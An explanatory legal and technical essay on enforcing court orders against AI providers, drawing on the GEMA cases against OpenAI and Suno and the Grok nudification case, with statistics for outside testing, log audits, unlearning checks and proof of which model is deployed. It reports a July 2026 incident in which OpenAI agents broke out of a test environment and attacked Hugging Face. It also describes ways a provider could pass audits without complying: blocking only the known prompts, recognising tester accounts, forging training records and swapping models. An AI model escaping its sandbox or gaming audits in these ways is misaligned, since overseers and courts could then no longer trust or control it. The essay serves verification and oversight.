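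The order usually doesn't bind others who already have copies of the model. A US injunction binds the parties, their employees and agents, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It doesn't bind a developer who downloaded the model earlier and works independently. The Suno judgment also forbids Suno from having others commit the banned acts, but that duty binds only Suno. GEMA would have to sue independent users separately. It could argue, following LG München I's reasoning, that a business that stores the model on a German server makes its own copy of the song.

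Further training produces thousands of variants under different names. Some may no longer reproduce the song and others may reproduce it more readily, so a claimant has to test each one. Wording like that in *Capconvert v Brown* could cover the variants, but it would not make the order bind more people.

| Where the model runs | Who can change its behaviour | Whom an order could bind |
|---|---|---|
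| Provider's chatbot | Provider | Provider |
| Another company's product, through the API | Provider, and the company within its product | Provider; the company in its own case |
| Cloud company's platform | Provider and cloud company, depending on their contract | Provider; the cloud company if it is a party or knowingly helps a breach |
| Business server with downloaded weights | That business | That business, in its own case |
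| Private computer with downloaded weights | Its owner | The owner, if the claimant can find them |

Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. An order against a provider should therefore name the API and the cloud platforms as well as the chatbot. For downloaded weights, a claimant will achieve more by taking action against the websites that distribute them than against each user. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting website can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and fails to remove it promptly.

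The EU ban on nudification systems avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on a judgment against one company. Under the AI Act, a company that builds an app on someone else's model and markets it under its own name is the provider of that app. It needs adequate safeguards of its own and can't defend itself by saying another company trained the model. A regulator still has to find the company and collect a fine from it, which is difficult if an anonymous developer runs the app from outside the EU.

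## Testing compliance from outside

GEMA, Offlimits and newspaper reporters can't inspect the weights or logs of the models they complain about, but they can open an account, send requests and keep the answers. One banned output proves that the safeguards failed at least once. If every answer is clean, testers can estimate an upper limit on how often the safeguards fail, but they can't prove that the safeguards never fail.

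### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a service produces a banned output at a rate $r$ for a certain kind of request. The chance that $n$ independent tests all come back clean is $(1-r)^n$. To find the highest rate that a clean series leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above $3/n$, at least 95% of such test series would have included a failure. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $3/n$.

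| Clean tests | Highest plausible rate | Failures this allows in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 18,000 | 0.017% | 167 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Testers can find a fairly common failure much more easily than they can rule out a rare one. If a prompt yields a banned output 1% of the time, 176 tries have an 83% chance of producing at least one, and 299 tries have a 95% chance. If the prompt yields a banned output once in 10,000 tries on average, 176 tries have less than a 2% chance.

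Usage limits and prices also affect how long an outside test takes and what it costs. According to LG München I, a free Suno account allows ten songs a day, so generating 3,000 recordings would take 300 days. The $30-a-month plan allows 2,000 songs a month, so the same test would take two months and cost $60.

The formula assumes independent tests, and repeating the same question doesn't fully meet that condition. Suppose 1% of all wordings of a question always produce the lyrics and the rest never do. A tester who runs 3,000 tests by trying ten wordings 300 times each has only about a 10% chance of finding the problem. A tester who tries 3,000 different wordings once each would almost certainly find it.

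The specification for the Munich order has this weakness, because its 18,000 answers come from only 180 different questions. If all the answers are clean, those questions have a very low failure rate. But 180 clean wordings, as a sample of what users might ask, only show that fewer than about 1.7% of wordings reliably fail.

### Calculating the chance instead of sampling

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate how likely it is to reproduce a passage, instead of sampling thousands of times. In Hayes and colleagues' method, probabilistic extraction, the tester gives the model the first part of a passage from the training data and gets the probability it assigns to each token of the actual continuation. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance $q$ that the model produces the exact continuation in one try. The passage counts as extractable with $n$ tries at probability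 $p$ if the continuation has at least a probability $p$ of appearing within $n$ tries. If $q$ is 0.001, for example, the continuation has an even chance of appearing within 693 tries. If $q$ is one in a million, sampling would need about 3 million tries to have a 95% chance of producing the continuation, while the calculation needs a single run through the text.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applied this method to whole books. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, used the first 50 tokens of each window as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50. For Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was above one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*. A probability of one half over 50 tokens requires an average of about 98.6% per token, so these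 passages are strongly memorised.

The method suits models with published weights, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can read its probabilities. ChatGPT's ordinary interface doesn't show them. LG München I noted that API customers could request the probabilities from before temperature and sampling were applied. But an API usually returns them only for the tokens in the answer and a few alternatives. A tester can then work out how likely an answer was, but often can't do the same for a lyric that the model didn't produce.

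Those figures can still help show where an answer came from. The court described methods that measure how certain a model was of each token, since certainty tends to be high for memorised text. These methods work even if the tester doesn't know what was in the training data.

The calculated chance is the chance that the model alone, given one particular prompt, copies the text exactly. It doesn't count altered lyrics, which the Munich order also bans, or account for any filter that would have stopped the answer. It is therefore better evidence of what the model has memorised than of what users receive.

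### How GEMA tested ChatGPT and Suno

In the OpenAI case, GEMA's lawyers used several accounts to put their simple questions to ChatGPT with GPT-4 and to custom chatbots running GPT-4o. They switched off web search and told the custom chatbots to act as an expert who knows all song lyrics and can reproduce them correctly and in full.

OpenAI objected that this role and the repeated testing had provoked the outputs, and that the lyrics did not appear consistently. LG München I found it implausible that such simple questions had provoked the outputs. GEMA had submitted further outputs for all nine songs, obtained with other plain questions. The court said these outputs would be enough even if the law required a copy to be repeatable.

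Switching off web search makes sense for proving that the lyrics are in the model. To test compliance with a ban on outputs, a tester should also ask the questions with search on, because many people use the chatbot that way and a user receives the same lyrics either way.

GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the same prompt repeatedly for its case against Suno. Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, so there are twice as many recordings as prompts. The last column shows how likely each series was to include an output that appears in 1% of recordings.

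| Song | Identical prompts | Recordings | Chance of finding a 1% output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 | 97% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 | 92% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 | 25% |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 | 21% |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 | 15% |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 | 8 | 8% |

GEMA then chose the clearest copy of each song for the court, and said the other recordings infringed its rights too. Choosing the clearest result is a fair way to prove that an output occurs, but it doesn't show how often it occurs. For the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", eight recordings were enough, which suggests a rate well above 1%. For "Atemlos", the rate could be anything from less than 1% to nearly 100%, depending on how many of the 352 recordings were recognisable.

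GEMA entered 3,779 prompts, but only 338 concerned the six works in the case against Suno, and LG München I treated the rest as irrelevant. It called Suno's complaint about thousands of complex prompts spread over months "simply wrong". The court also explained that repeating a prompt isn't provocation, because the probabilities stay the same as long as the prompt and the weights do. Repeatedly rewording the prompt with suggestive instructions, however, pushes the model towards a particular result.

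For the same reason, one output per song was enough to show memorisation. Even if only one attempt in 176 produced a match, that did not help Suno, because the service had 2.2 million visitors in one month. If one visitor in a thousand had entered the "Atemlos" prompt once, that rate would have produced about 12 copies.

Testing music also requires someone to decide whether an output matches the original. In the Suno case, the judges did this themselves. They had all the originals and outputs played aloud at the hearing and compared the sheet music. They counted themselves as average listeners and refused to appoint an expert. This approach works for six recordings but would be impractical for thousands, so a larger test would need software to pick out likely matches for people to hear.

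### How Offlimits and reporters tested Grok

On 9 March 2026, three days before the hearing, Offlimits made its video of a man undressing. The judge treated the companies' denial as if they had made it that same day, although their lawyers' letter is dated 6 March.

The two sides also argued about the evidence. At a meeting on 9 March, Offlimits said that its tests still worked but gave no details. The lawyers wrote the same day to ask for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. On 11 March, Offlimits sent examples it had made after the meeting and said that both free and paid accounts still produced unlawful images.

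The companies repeated the test themselves and Grok on X refused the prompts, but this did not persuade the Amsterdam District Court. If Grok accepted a prompt one time in five, a single repeat would still produce a refusal 80% of the time. A refusal on X is also weak evidence of how Grok would respond in its app or on its website.

Journalists had already found similar gaps. The Guardian made its bikini videos in January and also posted such material on X. Anyone with an account could see it within seconds, and the paper saw no sign of moderation.

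Reuters went further by testing twice. Nine of its reporters used clothed photographs of themselves and one another. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In late January, it did so for 29 of 43, or 67%. Both rates are far too high for a service that claims to have solved the problem. The drop doesn't show that Grok had improved, because a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed.

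### Ordinary use and deliberate probing

The $3/n$ limit applies only to requests like the ones tested. To estimate what ordinary users receive, a tester needs prompts that ordinary users would write. In the Suno case, GEMA supported its choice of prompts with forum posts and video tutorials in which people entered famous lyrics to make cover versions. This evidence was useful because Suno had claimed that nobody normally used the service this way.

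Deliberate probing instead measures how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards. A skilled attacker reads each refusal and adapts the next prompt, so the attempts are not independent and the $3/n$ bound doesn't apply. Testers can give more informative results by reporting how many people tried, for how long, and when they first succeeded. A court should see these results separately from those for plain questions, since responsibility may shift to a user who provokes an output.

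A tester can also sample what users have already published instead of prompting the model. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did this to estimate how many sexualised images Grok had produced and posted to X. Suppose a tester draws 20,000 images at random from 4 million public ones and finds 100 that an order bans. The estimated total is 20,000 banned images, with a 95% range of roughly 16,000 to 24,000. This method measures real use and doesn't generate new banned material, but it misses images that users keep private.

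### How a provider could pass without complying

A provider that knows the test prompts can pass the test by blocking little more than those prompts. In February 2025, a few weeks after GEMA's warning letter, a Suno user wrote on Reddit that a new error message appeared when they entered original lyrics. Suno says its filters reliably block the exact words of copyrighted lyrics. If so, GEMA's 176 prompts would now produce nothing, but the model might still generate the melody of "Atemlos" for someone who changed a few words.

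Keeping every prompt secret isn't fair to the provider either, because the provider can't check a complaint or fix a fault it can't reproduce. Under German law, both sides should show some openness. LG München I held that GEMA's warning letter was specific enough because it listed the works and linked to the recordings. The court said Suno should have raised any doubts and asked for suitable evidence.

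A good compromise is to disclose a random half of the prompts and keep the rest sealed. If the provider has fixed the underlying problem, both halves should improve equally. Suppose that, after the fix, 1,000 disclosed prompts produce no banned outputs and 1,000 sealed ones produce 20. If the fix had worked equally well on both halves, a split this uneven would occur about twice in a million tests.

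The provider could also treat testers differently. It might recognise a law firm's network address or payment card, or notice that one account has entered the same prompt 176 times. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Testers can similarly send a chatbot the same questions from known test accounts and from ordinary customers' accounts, then compare the results.

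Even a genuine pass can soon be out of date. The faulty Grok update of July 2025 was live for 16 hours. A short test at a random time once a month would have had about a 2% chance of falling in that period, a weekly test about 10%, and a daily test 67%.

### Tests that are illegal to run

Some tests would create the material that the order bans. The companies in the Amsterdam case refused to try prompts that gave a child's age. Refusing did not help them, but the judge did not tell them to break the law.

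Offlimits's own testing came close to the legal limit. It submitted images of a fictional girl whose age it estimated at about 14. One was clearly sexualised but contained no explicit nudity. Amsterdam District Court did not decide whether that image was illegal, because nobody can establish the age of a person who doesn't exist. The court still counted the images as a reason to doubt the safeguards. Other testers shouldn't rely on a court leaving the question open, because another court might decide it and find that the tester had committed a crime.

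One solution is to authorise particular testers by law. In November 2025, the British government proposed allowing approved AI developers and child protection organisations to check whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. Without such permission, outsiders can lawfully test only related abilities, such as undressing adults in images. It is a warning sign if a model does this, but a refusal doesn't show that it also blocks sexual images of children.

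Adult volunteers make the other half of the Amsterdam order much easier to test. The Reuters reporters could agree among themselves to the use of their photographs and still tell Grok that the person pictured had not consented. The resulting image may be lawful, but it still shows that Grok would have made it without consent.

Copyright is less of an obstacle when the owner runs the test. Suno argued that outputs requested by GEMA's representatives could not infringe GEMA's rights, and that entering full lyrics broke Suno's terms of use. The court banned the outputs anyway, and held that the terms were irrelevant to whether the model had memorised the songs. Independent researchers have less protection, since they lack the owner's permission and the provider can close their accounts.

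### A protocol for the nine lyrics

A court that wanted regular tests could appoint an independent expert, as Judge Patel did in the Napster case. An expert testing compliance with the Munich ban on outputs might work as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Before testing starts, the court approves the rules for what counts as a match, and the expert publishes the scoring software.
2. The expert writes 400 plain questions for each song, none of which quotes the lyrics, and asks each of the 3,600 questions five times.
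3. Half of these requests come from accounts that OpenAI knows about. The other half come from ordinary customers' accounts, with web search on for some and off for others.
4. A separate team tries to get round the safeguards, using 10,000 prompts that it fixes in advance.
5. The expert also sends 1,000 lawful requests that are close to the ban, to measure over-blocking.
6. The expert repeats the full test every three months and after each new model, and asks 90 plain questions a day at random times in between.
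7. When a test fails, the expert sends OpenAI the question, the time and the full answer. After the three-day deadline for a fix, the expert tests it with new wordings as well as the old one.

The second step produces 18,000 answers, the same number as the original specification, but from 20 times as many questions. If all the answers are clean, fewer than about 0.08% of such wordings reliably fail, compared with 1.7% under the original specification. The expert should keep a screen recording and, where possible, a link to the chat. OpenAI lets users create public links to their conversations, so both sides can examine the same copy.

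The specification allows one failure per 1,000 attempts to get around the safeguards. The expert can test this with 10,000 prompts, accept up to four failures, and still be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit. A provider with a true rate of one in 5,000, five times better than required, would pass about 95% of the time. The expert could instead use 3,000 prompts with no failures allowed, but the same provider would then fail 45% of the time.

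The daily questions are meant to catch sudden changes. Suppose an update disables the filter for 16 hours, and 5% of plain questions then produce lyrics. If the day's 90 questions are spread evenly, about 60 would fall within that period, and they would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. Asking all 90 at once would miss the period on one day in three.

The lawful requests matter because a chatbot that refused to discuss music would pass every other part of the protocol. GEMA has little reason to measure how often the chatbot refuses lawful requests, and the injunction doesn't forbid over-blocking, so the court would have to ask for this measurement. The results would help the court judge whether the benefits of a stricter filter outweighed the harm to users.

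The specification allows five wrongful refusals per 1,000 requests, but a single test of 1,000 requests often can't show whether a provider meets that limit. If the true rate is exactly 0.5%, a test will produce more than five wrongful refusals 38% of the time by chance. One or none shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, and ten or more show that it is above. If the test finds two to nine, the expert should send more requests before reporting a result.

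All of this concerns what users receive. Testing the Munich ban on copies in the weights requires access that only OpenAI can give.

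## Checking compliance from inside the company

A tester with an ordinary account sees only the model's answers. The provider also has the stored conversations, weights, training records and servers, any of which can show whether it has obeyed an order. But the provider controls all of this evidence, so a court also needs a way to check that it is complete and genuine.

### The company's word

The easiest evidence to get from inside a company is its own statement. In the Grok case, the Amsterdam district court (Rechtbank Amsterdam) ordered xAI to confirm in writing that it had complied and how. xAI objected that it had already explained its measures, but the judge found that explanation insufficient. The daily penalty for not sending the confirmation is the same as for breaking the bans.

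The order does not specify what evidence the confirmation must include. The companies' letter of 6 March was a weak confirmation. The passages of it in the judgment name filters and the dates they took effect but give no test results, and Offlimits got round the safeguards three days later.

In a US deletion order, the FTC required Everalbum to state in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted users' data and the models built with it. An executive who knowingly signs a false statement of this kind commits a crime. Breaking an FTC order can also cost a company more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach can count as a separate violation.

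A promise to delete data can be worthless if nobody checks it. After Facebook learned in 2015 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on Facebook users, it asked the firm to certify that the data had been deleted. The firm provided the certification, and Facebook relied on it without inspecting the firm's computers. In 2018, newspapers reported that copies still existed.

A company can also be wrong in good faith. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its software had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Perez, the first account described a single system straying from its task. Five weeks later, a technical report by OpenAI and an independent investigation instead described about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages, with 700 of the agents joining the attack.

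An executive at OpenAI can't personally know that a model contains no trace of "Atemlos". A sworn statement is more useful if it covers things the signer can check, such as the models and products in use, the dates of each change, the tests staff ran, and every failure they found. Someone can later compare each item with the company's records.

### Logs of real conversations

Conversation logs show what users received, which no set of test prompts can do. They would also help OpenAI obey another part of the Munich judgment, which requires the company to tell GEMA how often it used the lyrics.

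The longest public fight over such logs is the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete, which it normally erases within 30 days. The duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025, and the parties then argued over how many old logs the newspapers could see.

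The newspapers asked for 120 million of OpenAI's tens of billions of conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The two sides settled on 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, saying that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. The judges thought that the small share of logs, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected users well enough. They also noted that conversations without any copied articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

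A random sample of conversations is a poor way to check compliance with a ban on nine songs. If software found none of the banned lyrics in a sample of 20 million conversations, the true rate could still be one in 6.7 million. That would mean 3,000 banned answers in 20 billion conversations.

Searching every log would be better, and it might not cost much. If there are 20 billion conversations of 1,000 words each, checking every eight-word window would take about 28,000 hours on one processor core at the speed Ippolito and colleagues reported for their matching filter. At five cents an hour, that would cost $1,400, plus the cost of reading the conversations from storage.

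The search would miss heavily altered lyrics, so an expert would also have to read some conversations that the software had not flagged. A random sample of 3,000 would reveal little, because even if the expert found no lyrics in it, the software could still have missed them in 0.1% of the unflagged conversations, or 20 million. Drawing the 3,000 from unflagged conversations that mention one of the songs or singers would be more useful. If there are 100,000 of those, finding no lyrics in the sample would limit the misses among them to about 100.

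Anonymisation has to come after the search. Software that strips out names and places would probably remove "Bochum", which is both a city and one of the nine songs, and every window of text that had included the word would then fail to match. In a case like Brian Hood's, an auditor has to search for the person's name.

Removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous either. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days, reporters identified one woman from her searches. People tell chatbots far more than they type into a search box, including their symptoms, debts and children's names.

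Logs can mislead in several ways:

- They leave out some conversations, such as deleted chats and those of business customers whose contracts forbid storage. Someone who extracts lyrics on purpose can delete the chat afterwards.
- They may record what the model wrote and not what the filter let through, or the reverse. An auditor needs both. If a filter usually blocks 95 answers a day and the count drops to zero, it has probably broken.
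- The provider can edit them.

A simple technique makes later editing visible. At the end of each day $t$, the provider computes a fingerprint of the day's log $L_t$ together with the previous day's fingerprint:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, L_t)$$

The function $H$ gives a completely different result if even one letter of its input changes. If the provider sends $h_t$ to the court every evening, rewriting an old conversation would make every later fingerprint fail to match the court's copies.

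The provider could still leave a conversation out before computing the fingerprint. Outside testers can check for that because they have copies of their own chats. If the provider drops 5% of conversations at random, a tester who looks up 90 of their own has a 99% chance of finding at least one missing.

### Testing the weights

A model may contain a copy of a song even if its logs are clean, because a filter may have blocked every attempt to retrieve it. An expert with access to the weights can switch off the filters and the system prompt, then calculate the probability the model assigns to each word of a lyric. The computation takes seconds for nine lyrics, so the expense comes from the staff time and security precautions around it.

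An expert needs a baseline for this result, because even a model that had never seen "Atemlos" would predict some of its lines easily. The expert could commission 20 new lyrics in a similar style and calculate the average surprisal per token, $-\ln P$, for each. Suppose the new lyrics average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If "Atemlos" scores 1.2, six standard deviations lower, the model has almost certainly memorised it. A score of 3.1 would be unremarkable. A score of 9 would suggest that someone had trained the model to avoid the song, not that the model had never learned it.

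*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, divides the methods into two groups. Behavioural methods examine a model's responses, while parametric methods examine its weights or numbers derived from them. Some behavioural methods depend on material planted before training. For example, a lyrics website could insert an invented line into its copy of a song and later check whether a model completes it. Owners have to do this in advance, and GEMA can't plant anything in data that OpenAI has already used.

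In a study cited by the survey, a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another. A provider can therefore run many tests and publish only the favourable results. Xue and colleagues also warn that providers could cheat on verification and secretly keep the data. The court or its expert should choose the tests before seeing any results. These should include the relearning test, in which the expert trains a copy of the model on one verse and checks whether it recites the next.

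No test of this kind proves that a song is absent, because a different expert or procedure might still extract it.

### Records of how the model was made

Some orders concern what the provider did, and then the weights are the wrong place to look. Thudi and colleagues (2022) argue this in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Training moves the weights a little after each small batch $B$ of $b$ documents:

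$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{x \in B} g(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the change computed from document $x$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Only the average of these changes affects the weights, so two documents with changes of 2 and 4 have the same effect as two with changes of 1 and 5.

A provider could exploit this by training on a forbidden document, then searching its permitted data for batches with nearly the same averages and writing those into the training record. The forged record would lead to almost the same weights. Thudi and colleagues demonstrated this with small image classifiers and concluded that final weights can't prove whether a model was trained on a document, so an auditor has to examine the procedure.

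*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023) later weakened the argument somewhat by setting out conditions under which no other batch gives exactly the same weights. The conditions held at every point tested, so an auditor who reran the recorded steps exactly would notice a forgery. But large training runs use thousands of chips that add numbers in varying order, so an honest rerun also differs slightly from the original. The auditor therefore has to accept small differences, and a forger can try to keep the differences small enough to be accepted.

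Even an accurate training record doesn't prove that a model has lost the forbidden information. *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* (2024), by Binchi Zhang and colleagues, describes a provider that retrains without the forbidden data but picks batches of permitted data that push the weights in the same direction as the forbidden data would. The model therefore keeps some of the information. The paper also describes a faster method that forges the record without retraining. Its experiments also used small models. An auditor could block the first method by supplying a random number that fixes the order of the documents before training begins.

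Rerunning the training is expensive. Suppose the record divides an $800 million run into 1,000 stretches, and the provider falsified ten of them. Rerunning 100 stretches at random would cost $80 million and have only a 65% chance of including a falsified one. Searching the recorded data for the nine lyrics costs far less, but it shows only whether the lyrics are in that data, not whether the run used it. To make that second check possible, the provider has to deposit a fingerprint of the data with the court before training starts, which nobody did for the models now in use.

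How much a model's training record matters depends on the order. The Suno judgment forbids training on six works, and Everalbum had to delete every model developed even partly with certain data, so compliance with either order depends on which data was used to develop a model. The Munich ban concerns copies inside the model, so if the weights yield the second verse of "Bochum", the training record is irrelevant.

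### Proof that the tested model is the one in use

A provider could give the expert a cleaned model and keep the old one running for the public. The two versions could also differ by accident, since the public one may be a compressed copy of the cleaned model in which forgotten material has returned.

The simplest check compares answers from the two. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from both sources and compute

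$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the tested model, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the public service, and $k$ measures how similar two answers are. If answers agree in 60% of positions on average whichever source they come from, the result is zero. If answers from different sources agree in only 50%, it is 0.2.

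With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected a changed model 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that tests based only on text work poorly when the change is subtle or when the provider substitutes another model for only some requests. Two models that differ only in how they handle nine songs will look identical unless the prompts concern those songs.

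If the expert has the weights, they can run a stronger check. In TOPLOC, a method Ong and colleagues published in 2025, the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The expert later runs the same text through the tested weights and compares the fingerprints. In the researchers' experiments, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

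Secure hardware can show that the deployed model is the one that was tested, without giving the expert the weights each time. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and weights as it loads them, then signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer built in. Anyone can compare the signed fingerprint with that of the tested model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) found that running Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights on protected processors reduced the amount of text generated per second by less than 10%. On Nvidia's H100 graphics chips, the reduction was 4–8%.

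These protections were mainly designed to shield customers from a dishonest data centre, and they are weaker against someone who can physically tamper with the hardware. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD machines with equipment costing less than $1,000. With such keys, an attacker can make unprotected hardware look protected. The attack requires physical access to the server, and a provider under a court order has that access.

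A server's signature also proves nothing about requests sent to other servers. Apple deals with this in its Private Cloud Compute service by having the user's phone check each server's signature before sending it anything. A court could ask for the same check in ChatGPT's app, but that would not cover customers who use the API through their own software.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights, and with each answer it can supply a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights, which appeals to companies worried about trade secrets. But the proofs are slow to generate. zkGPT (Qu et al., 2025) took just under 25 seconds to generate one for GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 0.1 billion weights that answers in a fraction of a second.

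| Method | Measured cost | Size of model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers (Gao and colleagues) | About 10 answers per prompt | Up to 70 billion weights | Misses small or occasional changes |
| Fingerprints of calculations (Ong and colleagues) | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | About 10 billion | The expert needs the weights |
| Secure hardware (Chrapek and colleagues) | Up to 10% less output per second | Up to 70 billion | The provider has physical access |
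| Zero-knowledge proof, zkGPT (2025) | Under 25 seconds | 0.1 billion | Too slow for every answer |
| Zero-knowledge proof, ZKTorch (2025) | About 20 minutes | 6 billion | Too slow for every answer |
| Zero-knowledge proof, zkLLM (2024) | Under 15 minutes | 13 billion | Too slow for every answer |

A court wouldn't need a proof for every answer. The provider could commit to its weights in advance, and each day an expert could demand proofs for 100 randomly chosen past answers. If 5% of the answers came from a different model, the expert would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. At 15 minutes each, 100 proofs would take 25 hours on one machine. Proofs would take far longer for the much larger models behind leading chatbots, so secure hardware is the more realistic option for now.

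All these methods identify a model but don't show that it is lawful, so they are useful only together with tests of what the model contains.

### Experts, monitors and regulators

Having claimants check compliance is awkward. GEMA has a strong motive to look for violations, but OpenAI won't willingly show its weights to an opponent in court. German courts already have a procedure for this problem in patent and copyright cases. An independent expert inspects the defendant's premises or software, and the report goes first to the claimant's lawyers, who may not share it with their client. The judge then decides which parts the claimant can see. This procedure works less well if the weights are on servers in the United States, where a German court can't send its expert without help.

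US courts can appoint experts and monitors too. In 2013 a judge appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich to monitor Apple after finding that it had conspired to fix the prices of e-books. Apple fought the appointment and complained about a bill of $138,432 for the first two weeks. That would be a large bill for a small developer, but a very small one for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. Bromwich was assessing how Apple taught its employees about antitrust law, whereas a monitor of an AI model would need engineers.

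The 2002 settlement of the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft is a closer precedent. It set up a committee of three software experts who could read the company's source code under a duty of confidentiality. In exchange, nobody could use the committee's findings as evidence in court. This arrangement helps get faults fixed but would be useless to a claimant who wants a fine.

Inspecting on the provider's own machines also has risks. In the New York Times case, OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search its training data on two virtual machines. In November 2024, after the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure, and blamed a change that the newspapers had requested. An expert should therefore keep a separate copy of the results, even if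 the training data has to stay on the provider's machines.

Regulators don't need a lawsuit to examine a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Grok, under the EU's AI Act. It can do so if the documents a provider has supplied are insufficient, or to investigate risks across the whole EU market. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

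That passage of the AI Act doesn't mention weights, but its wording is broad enough to cover tests on them. The Commission's evaluations have a narrower purpose, which is to check whether a provider meets the Act's own duties, such as having a policy for complying with copyright law. The Commission can't enforce the Munich injunction for GEMA, although an evaluation that found memorised lyrics would interest the Munich court.

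Most laws give much less. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully specifies what evidence a company must preserve or when the system may restart. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence. Companies already offer some access voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that evaluators work inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to the arrangement. But a company can withdraw this access when it dislikes the findings.

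### Florida's request

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, asking the court to make outside safeguards compulsory. A federal judge sent the case back to state court because the federal court lacked jurisdiction over the consumer protection claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. It would also forbid OpenAI to misrepresent ChatGPT's safety or to prolong conversations to keep users engaged. In *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, Walker and Lotz (2026) summarise the state's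 argument that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology.

The motion cites as evidence the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents entered outside systems. It also relies on the company's own calls for regulation: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This argument is clever but not very strong, because supporting a slowdown together with competitors, as Altman did, is different from agreeing to an order that binds only OpenAI.

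The request has no binding force unless the court grants it, and it is hard to see how a judge could do so in its current wording. Florida's procedural rules, like the federal ones, require such orders to be worded specifically. The phrase "independent safety guardrails" does not specify who counts as independent, what the guardrails must prevent or how well they must work. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* calls them "third-party guardrails", which suggests that an outside company would supply them. That company would be a poor choice to test its own safeguards. An order that named an auditor, listed the tests and set a permitted failure rate would be easier to obey and enforce.

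### Trade secrets and privacy

Providers object to inspections partly because they could expose trade secrets. That is a good reason not to hand over a copy of the weights, since a leak would give competitors a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and let strangers run it without any filter. But an expert measuring how likely a model is to recite the lyrics of "Atemlos" needs only the model's output probabilities. The expert's software can run on the provider's servers and send out only those probabilities. The court can then keep the method public without disclosing the weights.

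Privacy is the stronger objection because the people at risk are not parties to the dispute. In the newspaper case, the preservation order required OpenAI to keep chats that ChatGPT users had tried to delete, and Wang turned down individual users who asked to take part. A claimant's lawyers can find out how often a chatbot produced the lyrics of "Bochum" without reading unrelated chats, such as a stranger's medical questions.

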